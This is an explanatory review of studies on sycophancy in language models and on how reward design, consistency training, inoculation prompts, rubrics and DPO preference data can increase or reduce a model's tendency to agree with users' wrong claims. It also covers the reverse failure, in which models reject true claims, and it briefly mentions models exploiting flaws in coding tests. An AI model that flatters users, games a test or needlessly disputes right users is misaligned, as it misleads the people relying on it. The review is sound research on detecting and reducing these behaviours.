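Other models benefited less. On the same kind of test, the share of changed answers fell by 9 points for Phi-3. It rose by 1 to 3 points for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which is within the noise. The researchers had to choose the Phi-3 version by hand because their automatic rule picked one that ignored the user's opinion by giving the same answer every time. They spotted this by checking accuracy, which requires an answer key. In a separate test with repeated pressure from the user, all five models held their position longer, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

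The experiments also raise doubts about whether the theory explains the improvement. When the researchers removed the prediction score, training collapsed onto a single answer, as the theory suggests it could. But when they kept only the prediction score, which does not depend on the answer a response gives, the share of changed answers still fell by 14 points. The researchers suggest that the prompt may have helped, because it told the model that answers more common than expected would score higher.

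Mytsyk and colleagues also tried related scoring rules. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has stronger guarantees of honesty in small groups, but it did not significantly reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum has weaker guarantees and doesn't require predictions, and it worked about as well as the original. They conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more is what matters. If so, the method is closer to a correction for popular answers than to a test of honesty, but one run per method is too little evidence to tell.

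### When consistency entrenches sycophancy

A simpler way to train without an answer key is to favour responses that agree with the model's other responses, but this can make an already sycophantic model worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. These methods do not use reinforcement learning with a reward. They fine-tune a model on its own selected or revised outputs, or train it to respond alike to different versions of a prompt.

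The researchers made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on a small set of arithmetic problems. The models then endorsed users' wrong answers 78% of the time on average. The researchers next applied each consistency method and measured the change. These are the average changes for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| What the method favours | Change in sycophancy, in points |
|---|---|
| The response the model finds most probable | +4.2 |
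| Responses that match across answer formats | +4.2 |
| The model's own revision of its first draft | +7.8 |
| Responses labelled with the model's own score | +6.0 |
| The best of three differently generated responses, chosen by a separate model | −1.7 |
| The same output with and without a misleading cue | +10.0 |
| The same activations with and without a misleading cue | +18.8 |

Sycophancy fell in only 25% of the 174 runs. The same methods often reduced other kinds of misbehaviour, such as exploiting flaws in a coding test. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency tends to remove those behaviours because they vary from one response to the next, whereas agreeing with the user is a simple habit that appears in nearly every response.

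This helps explain why Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training made Gemini less sycophantic. They started with an ordinary model whose answers were mostly sound when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so those answers made good targets. Africa and Mani started with models whose answers already had the fault. They also found that the five methods that generate training examples raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training, but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-trained versions.

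Selecting among responses seems to be part of the reason sycophancy rose. When the researchers fine-tuned models on their single most likely response, with no selection or revision, average sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. But the comparison is weak, because only one of the selection methods differed significantly from this control, and most of them also sampled responses more randomly. Using an outside judge did not solve the problem. When a public reward model chose the best response for fine-tuning, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points.

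The Bayesian Truth Serum differs from these methods because it rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, whether or not most of the group gives them. Suppose 78% of a model's responses endorse a false claim. A reward for matching the majority would favour endorsement. The Bayesian Truth Serum would also favour endorsement if the group had predicted that 60% of responses would endorse the claim, but it would favour the correction if the group had predicted 90%. Mytsyk and colleagues tested their reward on models that were much less sycophantic than this, so it is unknown whether a heavily sycophantic model would overestimate or underestimate how often its responses endorse a false claim. Before using either approach, a developer would need at least a small set of labelled claims to find out how often the model already gives in.

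## Can rewarding justified agreement teach flattery?

Even a reward that scores every response correctly can teach a model to agree with everyone. When nearly all the users in a training set are right, always agreeing earns almost as much reward as checking each claim, and it is easier to learn.

A model that always agrees can even earn more than one that checks. In the earlier example, where 90 of 100 claims were right, the checking model led by ten points only because it never made a mistake. Suppose instead that its checks are right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and that each correct response earns one point.

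| Share of claims that are right | Average reward for checking | Average reward for always agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Always agreeing earns the most reward when the share of claims that are right is higher than the accuracy of the model's checks. If 90% of claims are right and the checks are 80% accurate, the model wrongly faults a true claim in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and rightly faults a false one in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. So even when a check goes against the user, there is a 69% chance that the user is right, and the model does best by ignoring the check. Agreeing is sensible for the training set, but it becomes sycophancy when the model meets users who are wrong more often.

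The model would still gain reward by correcting errors it is sure about, such as 18 − 12 = 5, so the danger of teaching flattery is greatest for harder claims. But if every claim in training is right, even perfect checking earns no more reward than always agreeing.

### Confirming right answers

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested the case where every claim the user makes is right. The researchers fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. The GCD of 192 and 160, for example, is 32. In some prompts the user asked for a GCD, and in others the user proposed the correct answer and asked the model to confirm it.

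The model got better at GCD problems and at related problems about remainders. It also confirmed wrong answers more often, although its training included no examples of that. The effect extended to other mathematics and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

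They then tried adding examples in which the assistant corrects users about capital cities. Just mixing these in did not prevent the problem, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it reduced the mathematical improvement. Penalising departures from the original model's behaviour on the added examples looked more promising, though results varied widely across six training runs. When the researchers compared corrections on different subjects, only corrections of wrong GCD answers protected the model on GCD questions.

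Other researchers have since used the same kind of training to produce sycophantic models on purpose. Africa and Mani studied consistency training using models that had learned to endorse wrong answers after training on GCD problems in which the user was always right.

### How instructions during training change the outcome

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that adding a sentence to the training prompts could reduce the effect. They trained a small Gemma model on 1,000 GCD problems with correct user answers. They added an instruction such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to each prompt and left the training replies unchanged. When tested without the instruction, the model confirmed fewer wrong answers than one trained on the original prompts, both on GCD problems and on other tasks. Most of the successful instructions slightly reduced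 the model's accuracy on GCD problems.

The paper offers a simple formula for why this works. Roughly,

change in ordinary behaviour = k × (level in the training replies − starting level with the instruction),

where k measures how well learning carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training replies call for 100% agreement and k is 1. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training adds 80 points. If an instruction already raises its agreement to 90%, only 10 points remain to learn, and only those carry over once the instruction is gone.

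Instructions that did not raise sycophancy in the starting model also failed to protect it, as the formula predicts. But the correlation between how much an instruction raised sycophancy and how much it protected the model was only 0.57, and three instructions that raised sycophancy a lot gave little protection. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Telling the model at test time that the user might be wrong helped only slightly.

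Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers at least as often as before. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and sycophantic agreement have nearly unrelated directions in a model's activations. Training a model to stop complimenting users may therefore not stop it from agreeing with their wrong answers.

Later experiments give exact rates for larger models. *Inoculate or Reflect*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test on Qwen3-8B. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports tests on models with about 30 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model affirmed a wrong answer after training on right ones.

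| Model | Source | Ordinary training | With an inoculation instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | *Inoculate or Reflect* | 52.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Africa and Holmes | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Africa and Holmes | 14.9% | 14.7% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the instructions differed and Africa and Holmes also added examples without the unwanted behaviour. They report no rate for the untrained models under the same conditions, so some of OLMo's 14.9% may have been present before training. A third large model, Gemma-4-31B, did not become sycophantic at all. Training only on right answers can teach false agreement, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

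The Qwen3-8B experiment also measured how often the models disputed correct users. The model trained with the instruction did so 14.7% of the time, close to the untrained model's 13.2%. In another repair, the already sycophantic model wrote reflections on what should matter in such a conversation and was then trained on them. This cut its agreement with wrong users to 1.8%, but it now disputed correct users 54.3% of the time.

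Inoculation mostly kept sycophancy from appearing in ordinary prompts. But when the test prompt told the model to always agree with the user, the inoculated model's sycophancy rose from 11.9% to 97.4%, compared with a rise from 0% to 37.4% for the model trained on reflections. This experiment used one model and one training run, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

All these GCD experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given replies. GRPO might teach less false agreement from the same prompts. Once every response in a group sampled for a prompt confirms the right answer, GRPO stops updating the model on that group, whereas supervised training keeps making the given replies more likely. But when some responses in a group wrongly dispute the user, GRPO reinforces the ones that agree, whether the model checked the user's answer or just copied it.

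The order of each reply may also matter. In a sample reply from Wichers and colleagues, the assistant says "Excellent work!" before it works through the calculation, so the model learns to give a verdict before checking it. Putting the calculation first might make checking easier to learn, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Agreement written into a rubric

In the GCD experiments, every reply in the training data was correct. A rubric can introduce false agreement more directly by describing a good quality, such as supportiveness, in a way that rewards agreeing with users who are wrong.

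Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the rubrics without mentioning sycophancy. Each value had an emphasised rubric, with instructions for the judge to prioritise it, and a suppressed rubric, with instructions to prioritise its opposite. The emphasised rubric for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the one for supportiveness favoured responses that "validate their views". Many users deserve that validation, but neither rubric required the judge to check whether a given user did.

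The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 GRPO steps with each rubric, plus once with a neutral one. They sampled eight responses per prompt, and a judge scored each from 1 to 5. They then used a separate grader, given the validity of each claim, to measure unwarranted agreement.

| Rubric | Unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

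Emphasised rubrics produced 2.95 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than suppressed ones, and about two points of that gap came from emphasised rubrics raising agreement above the neutral level. The gap is small, but all 20 rubrics produced more unwarranted agreement when emphasised than when suppressed, which would happen by chance only about once in a million tries. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was 5.98 points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

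The effect is surprisingly modest given how blunt some of the rubrics were. The user-compliance rubric instructed the judge to penalise any response that corrected the user's claims. Perhaps the 3-billion-parameter model changed slowly, or the judge didn't apply the rubrics literally. The suppressed rubrics were also blunt, and many explicitly called for corrections, so the gap is between the effects of two opposite pressures on the model.

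It also provides little evidence of how often ordinary rubrics cause this problem, because the researchers chose values that seemed risky. They began with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values found in real conversations with AI. A language model rated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy, and the researchers then tested 200 that scored high and were fairly common. For each of these, the model predicted which of two replies a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer in 20 scenarios. It predicted a preference for the sycophantic reply 90% of the time for the highest-scoring values and 55% of the time for safety.

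When the researchers repeated the training with 20 values picked at random, the direction of the effect depended on the value. Emphasising self-expression increased unwarranted agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations reduced it. The wording of the rubrics explains some of this difference. The emphasised rubric for self-expression rewarded making the user feel "understood and validated", whereas the one for realistic expectations penalised failing to correct unrealistic assumptions.

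The test set contained no valid claims, so the experiment can't show whether the suppressed rubrics led models to dispute users who were right. They could easily have done so. The suppressed rubric for narrative integrity, for example, rewarded questioning the user's account. The lower rate of unwarranted agreement under that rubric could reflect better judgment or just more frequent disagreement.

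### Preference data with no visible flattery

Checking a dataset for sycophantic examples may not be enough either. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the public training pipeline of OLMo-3-7B. They asked 1,000 factual questions that all their models answered correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

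Much of the increase came from pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. This is a cheap way to make preference data, because the larger model's response is usually better. But Qwen3-32B also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

| Training pairs | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12% |
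| Qwen3-32B preferred, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B preferred, Qwen3-32B rejected | 0.6% |

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. DPO trains a policy as if it were following a hidden reward that explains the preferences. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the pairs is

log(probability under the preferred model / probability under the rejected model).

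This reward is high for anything the preferred model is more likely to write than the other model, including behaviour that never appears in the pairs. If the preferred model gives in 22.5 times as often, the reward for giving in is log 22.5, or about 3.1. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

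The pairs themselves looked harmless. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. The preferences also followed the evidence. When only one response in a pair endorsed a premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. An auditor using validity labels would probably have approved this dataset.

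Blank and colleagues tried to filter the problem out with a method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which supports the idea that the contrast between the two models causes most of the increase.

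It is less clear that sycophancy itself passes from one model to the other. Larger models tend to be both more sycophantic and better at following instructions. Some of the challenges were also instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately," so a model that learned to follow instructions more closely would also give in more often. The test included only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it can't rule out that the model that switched just 0.6% of the time would also reject corrections when it is wrong. The experiments trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

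### Agreement and confidence

If training for agreement also made a model overconfident, it would undermine the confidence thresholds described earlier for deciding when to agree. Sahoo (2026) tested for this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model received 1 point for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the answer and 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for confident language.

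After 750 GRPO steps, the model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Sahoo compared the probability the model gave its chosen option with how often that option was right.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Reward for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 is well within chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment does not show the collapse named in the paper's title. Sahoo also fitted a correction to each model's probabilities using 200 of the questions. On the other 800, the correction reduced the error to 0.042 for the model trained to agree, 0.037 for the one trained on correct answers and 0.060 for the untrained one. Sahoo interprets the gap between the two trained models as damage that such a correction can't fully undo, but the gap is small,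 and the untrained model had the largest error.

The result is only weakly reassuring. The paper's main results don't include how often the trained model agreed with wrong users, so the reward may have had little effect. Before training, the model already corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled cases. The calibration test also contained no user opinions, and a model could stay well calibrated on plain questions while becoming overconfident whenever a user suggests an answer.

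### Writing rubrics and choosing prompts

A rubric for supportiveness should specify what the model may support. It can reward acknowledging the user's feelings, confirming what the evidence supports and kindly correcting the rest, instead of rewarding validation of the user's views. The judge also needs information on which claims are right. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the training prompts already had validity labels, but the judge received only the user's message, the response and the rubric.

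Before training with a rubric, developers can test it by having the judge score pairs of responses, one agreeing and one correcting, to claims known to be true or false. The agreeing response should score higher when the claim is true and lower when it is false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a similar test to find risky values, but they asked a language model to imagine the judge's preferences. Running the actual judge with the rubric would be more informative, and including true claims would reveal rubrics that reward contradiction.

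The training prompts need enough wrong claims that checking earns more reward than always agreeing. In the calculation above, a model whose checks are right 80% of the time needs more than 20% of the claims to be wrong, and an even split is enough for any model that checks better than chance. Each subject needs its own wrong claims, since corrections about capital cities did not protect the Gemma model on GCD problems. If a developer can't add wrong claims, an inoculation instruction may help, but the developer should also test the model with prompts that ask it to agree.

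When building preference data, developers should inspect the responses and also measure the sycophancy of the models that write them. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar rates of sycophancy for the preferred and rejected responses, for instance by letting a judge pick both from a large pool of models. When they trained OLMo only on pairs chosen this way, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with the full dataset. Since it still rose, and nothing visible in the pairs predicted this, developers also need to challenge the trained model's answers, both when they are right and when they are wrong.

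## Does rewarding correction make models reject true claims?

When nearly every user in a training set is wrong, a model can earn more reward by contradicting everyone than by checking each claim. Suppose users are wrong 90% of the time, and the model gets +1 for agreeing with a true claim or correcting a false one and −1 otherwise. A model that always corrects the user averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per claim, while one that judges each claim with 85% accuracy averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

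| Share of users who are wrong | Always correcting | Judging with 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Rewarding correction can teach a model to reject true claims, which is the reverse of the earlier problem with flattery. Correcting every user earns more reward than judging each claim when users are wrong more often than the model's judgement is right. If a model that had learned to correct everyone then met users who were right 90% of the time, its average reward would be −0.8.

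Training sets meant to reduce sycophancy can easily become this lopsided, because the obvious examples to collect are cases where a model agreed with someone who was wrong.

### Training on errors alone

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the extreme case by using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter coding model to judge Python functions instead of users' claims. The model could call a function correct, or call it buggy and give an input that makes the function fail. A program then tested that input.

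In one run, every function in the training set had a bug. After 10 steps the model called 92% of buggy test functions buggy, compared with 26% when the training set also included correct functions. But by step 30 it called none of the correct test functions correct, down from 80% before training.

The researchers also measured how much an update on one function shifts the model's verdict on others. The coding model scored 0.95 before training, on a scale where 1 means that training can't shift the verdict on buggy functions without also shifting it on correct ones. Early updates therefore mostly taught the model to say "buggy" more often, and only the correct functions in the training set could counteract this.

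Even with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, unequal rewards can favor the verdict "buggy". The model received a fixed reward b whenever it called a function correct, even if the function had a bug. Let m be the average reward for trying to prove that a buggy function is buggy. Saying "buggy" instead of "correct" gets the model m − b more reward on buggy functions and b less on correct ones. A model that can't yet tell buggy functions from correct ones therefore gains by saying "buggy" more often when m − b is larger than b, or m is more than twice b.

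In Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller calculation, the limit is a ratio of about 2.2. They trained each of two coding models at ratios of 2 and 3. At 2, the models labeled correct functions as correct 79% and 78% of the time after 100 steps, about as often as before training. At 3, the rates were 45% and 52%. Each result comes from a single run, but both models changed as the calculation predicted.

### What anti-sycophancy training did to right users

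In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to resist users' false claims would still accept true ones. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, had the user tentatively suggest the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. The table gives the range across three models with about 7 billion parameters. The last column comes from a separate test in which the user's question contained an error.

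| Method | Accepts a right suggestion | Answers correctly despite a user's error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 60.9–75.2% | 4.2–9.3% |
| Supervised training to disagree with errors | 27.4–46.7% | 20.1–23.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 35.9–50.2% | 28.0–37.0% |
| SMART, the paper's own method | 64.8–79.6% | 42.6–50.3% |

The paper doesn't report an acceptance rate for untrained models with an ordinary prompt, so the first row is the closest baseline. Relative to that row, supervised training to disagree gained 14 to 16 points when users were wrong and lost 27 to 40 points when they were right. The losses outweigh the gains unless users are wrong much more often than they are right.

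A model trained on equal numbers of true and false statements can still become more likely to reject true ones. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge statements from mathematics papers. They used 3,026 pairs of a true statement and a corrupted copy, and trained with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Always answering "false" would have earned only half the available reward. Yet after training, the model called true statements false 51.5% of the time, up from 38.5% before.

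That rise makes the training look worse than it was, because the original model often ran out of space before giving a verdict. Readers can calculate the full breakdown from the rates in the paper.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, called true | 21.0% | 48.5% |
| True statement, called false | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| True statement, no verdict | 40.5% | 0% |
| False statement, called false | 38.0% | 79.0% |
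| False statement, called true | 26.5% | 20.5% |
| False statement, no verdict | 35.5% | 0.5% |

Among the true mathematical statements that received a verdict, the share called false fell from about 65% to 51.5%, so the model improved on true statements as well as false ones. It was still too sceptical to be much use, because it rejected more than half of the true statements it judged.

The balanced reward did little to discourage the model from rejecting true statements. When true and false statements are equally common, accuracy depends only on the gap between how often the model says "false" to false statements (here 79.0%) and to true ones (51.5%). If both rates fell by 20 points, the model would reject far fewer true statements, but its accuracy and reward would stay the same. With a balanced set, a model can't score well by always saying "false", but one with weak judgement can still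 favour that answer.

Cheng and colleagues warn that if only 1% of the statements in a body of work were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's "false" verdicts would be right. The official benchmark can hide this problem because it contains only corrupted statements. The model's score on the benchmark's disproof task rose from 40% to 87%, but the researchers discount that result because a model could achieve it by saying "false" more often.

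### Needless challenges to sound questions

Users often assume claims without stating them, as when someone asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from space. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared methods for catching false premises like this one on four sets of questions. Most of the methods were prompts, such as instructing the model to look for false premises or to fact-check each premise separately, and none trained a model by reward.

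In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also challenged more true ones. Simply asking the model to answer the question was worst or nearly worst at catching false premises, but it handled sound questions best.

The researchers attributed most of the problem to fact-checking. Given individual premises from questions about cancer, models rejected at least 93% of the false ones in all but one setting, but never accepted more than about 42% of the true ones. They tended to reject claims they could not confirm. A reward based on their labels would therefore teach a model to dispute true claims, even if true and false claims were equally common and agreeing and correcting earned equal rewards.

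Google's Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer true premises when it reasoned before judging them. This happened in all eight comparisons, with drops of up to 15 points.

Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13%. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, but most questions are clearly sound. The best all-round fact-checker on their synthetic questions, Gemini with web search, rejected 93.7% of false premises and accepted 76.3% of true ones. If it checked 1,000 questions with one premise each, and 130 of those premises were false, it would rightly challenge about 122 users and needlessly challenge about 206, so nearly two-thirds of its challenges would be mistaken.

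### Retreating into doubt

A model can also fail a user who is right by expressing uncertainty instead of agreeing. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real Chinese searches, and let them answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Some prompts stated the user's belief, and others added an instruction not to go along with the user unless the claim was true. The study tested prompting, not training. The table shows how often each model answered correctly without and with the instruction.

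| Model | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.0% → 55.9% | 51.7% → 54.4% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 71.0% → 64.4% | 56.1% → 63.3% |
| DeepSeek | 48.1% → 44.8% | 47.4% → 47.3% |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 63.9% → 57.2% | 54.8% → 51.6% |
| Doubao | 52.7% → 42.5% | 42.1% → 37.8% |
| Doubao, with reasoning | 73.1% → 69.5% | 63.0% → 58.5% |

In all six settings, the instruction lowered accuracy when the user was right. Only Qwen became more accurate when the user was wrong. With reasoning, Qwen nearly stopped responding to the user's belief and was almost equally accurate whether the user was right or wrong. Its average accuracy over the two cases barely changed, from 63.6% to 63.9%, because it lost most of the accuracy it gained with wrong users by contradicting right ones.

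DeepSeek and Doubao answered "uncertain" more often instead. When the user was right, Doubao without reasoning gave that answer 47.3% of the time, up from 31.8%. It also gave fewer wrong answers, so whether the change was an improvement depends on how "uncertain" is scored. If a right answer counts +1, a wrong one −1 and "uncertain" 0, Doubao's average score rose by 0.050 when the user was wrong and fell by 0.049 when the user was right. Under this scoring, the two effects cancel if users are right about half the time, and the change lowers the overall score if they are right more often. Some of the increase in "uncertain" answers may have come from a separate part of the instruction, which explained when to give that answer.

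### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

In all these tests, the user or statement is simply right or wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) looked at how models respond to evidence. In the first turn of its test, the model answers a question on its own. The second turn depends on whether that answer was right.

- If the answer was right, a simulated user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. Switching to a wrong answer counts as "unsupported yielding".
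- If the answer was wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. Switching to the right answer counts as "rational updating".

A good model yields rarely and updates often. The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact verification (EX-FEVER) and mathematical word problems (AQuA). Before further training, three of the models yielded in 50% to 74% of cases on average, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, in 17%. All four updated in 54% to 64% of cases. The models gave the same note less weight when it was presented as the user's own opinion, and their update rates fell by 7 to 15 percentage points.

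Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model separately on three sets of preference pairs. The first set favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, the second favoured updating when given evidence, and the third combined the two. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Less yielding and more updating are improvements.

| Dataset | Pressure pairs only: yielding | Pressure pairs only: updating | Both kinds: yielding | Both kinds: updating |
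|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact verification, training only against pressure reduced the model's updating more than it reduced its yielding. Adding the evidence pairs restored almost all of the lost updating. But on the word problems, the combined training made the model yield more often than before.

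Across the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, training models to resist pressure reduced yielding to it in 12 cases. In 9 of those 12, updating on evidence got worse on at least one measure. Training only on evidence pairs increased updating in 13 cases, but it also increased yielding in 7 of those. When the training data combined pressure and evidence pairs, 7 of the 16 cases still improved on one measure and worsened on another. Supervised training on the preferred responses gave similar counts, with 6 of 16 cases showing this mixed result on the combined data.

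These counts treat small and large losses alike, so a fall of 1.2 points on one measure is enough to make a case a trade-off. But some losses were large even when training used both kinds of pair. This combined training reduced Llama-3.2-3B's updating on EX-FEVER by 24.3 points.

The combined sets were also unbalanced. The researchers pooled the pairs they had, so Llama-3.1 trained on 875 evidence pairs and 336 pressure pairs. A more even mix might have prevented the extra yielding on word problems, but they did not try one. Training Qwen3-8B against pressure with DPO raised its yielding on all four datasets, so for that model the method failed before any trade-off could arise.

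The notes in this test always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect score for updating. A higher score may therefore reflect trust in notes rather than better judgement of evidence. Ma and colleagues did not study false or conflicting evidence.

### Why the two behaviours move together

Ma and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. They scored each neuron and attention head (a component that moves information between words) separately for yielding and for updating. The score is the change in the component's activation when the second message arrives, multiplied by how strongly the component affects the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. They then compared the 50 highest-scoring components for yielding with the 50 highest for updating.

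On TruthfulQA, the two lists shared 32 to 45 of 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of 50 attention heads, depending on the model. Random lists of neurons would almost never overlap. To test whether high-scoring components affect the answer, the researchers copied the activations of these components from a run with a second message into a run without one. Copying the top 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect on the answer, while copying random components had almost no effect.

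Ma and colleagues also found a direction in the activations for each behaviour by averaging the change that the second message causes. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. The method makes the directions more alike, because each is the difference between having a second message and having none, so both include any effect that a second message has regardless of its content. This could explain the apparent conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that warranted and unwarranted agreement have almost unrelated directions in the middle layers. Some of the components that the two behaviours share may likewise be ones that the model generally uses to choose between two answers.

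The shared components explain how training against yielding could damage updating, but the damage may be avoidable. When the researchers removed the part that the two directions shared and steered the models with what remained of each, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. The gains were small, and this test used only TruthfulQA, where one question could change a rate by one or two points.

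### Training on both kinds of user

The idea of balancing the two cases predates these studies. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn, which produced a branching tree of conversations. Each reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the points scored by the replies that followed from it. A reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later.

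The researchers turned pairs of competing replies into preference data. This data had more examples of resisting a wrong answer than of accepting a right one, so they discarded some of the resisting examples to even the numbers. They then trained models on the preferred replies and applied DPO. They call this method Persuasion-Balanced Training. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Adopts a right answer |
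|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| | Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

For the two Llama models, balanced training removed the trade-off. It did better than resistance training alone when users were wrong, and performance did not drop when users were right. In the larger model, resistance training did not improve resistance, partly because the model learned to refuse to answer in some runs. For a third model, Mistral-7B, balanced training reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. How often the model kept right answers rose from 25.3% to 53.0%, and how often it adopted them fell from 65.6% to 59.2%, though that drop is within the variation between runs.

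Testing only whether models resist misinformation would have wrongly favoured resistance training over balanced training. When an opponent argued for misinformation over several turns, the 70-billion-parameter model adopted it 60.8% of the time before either training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resistance training.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8-billion-parameter model decided when to switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded did not significantly improve the prediction. Relying on these probabilities is roughly what a developer would want on trivia, where models can often recognise a right answer that they failed to produce. It gives less protection on subjects the model knows poorly, because the model can give a plausible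 falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to professional knowledge and safety with a test called DuET-PD. A simulated user argues against the model's first answer for three turns, defending the right answer if the model was wrong and a wrong one if it was right. On knowledge questions, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B gave up 96.7% of its right answers and 98.7% of its wrong ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two. GPT-4o gave up 51.1% of its right answers and 85.3% of its wrong ones.

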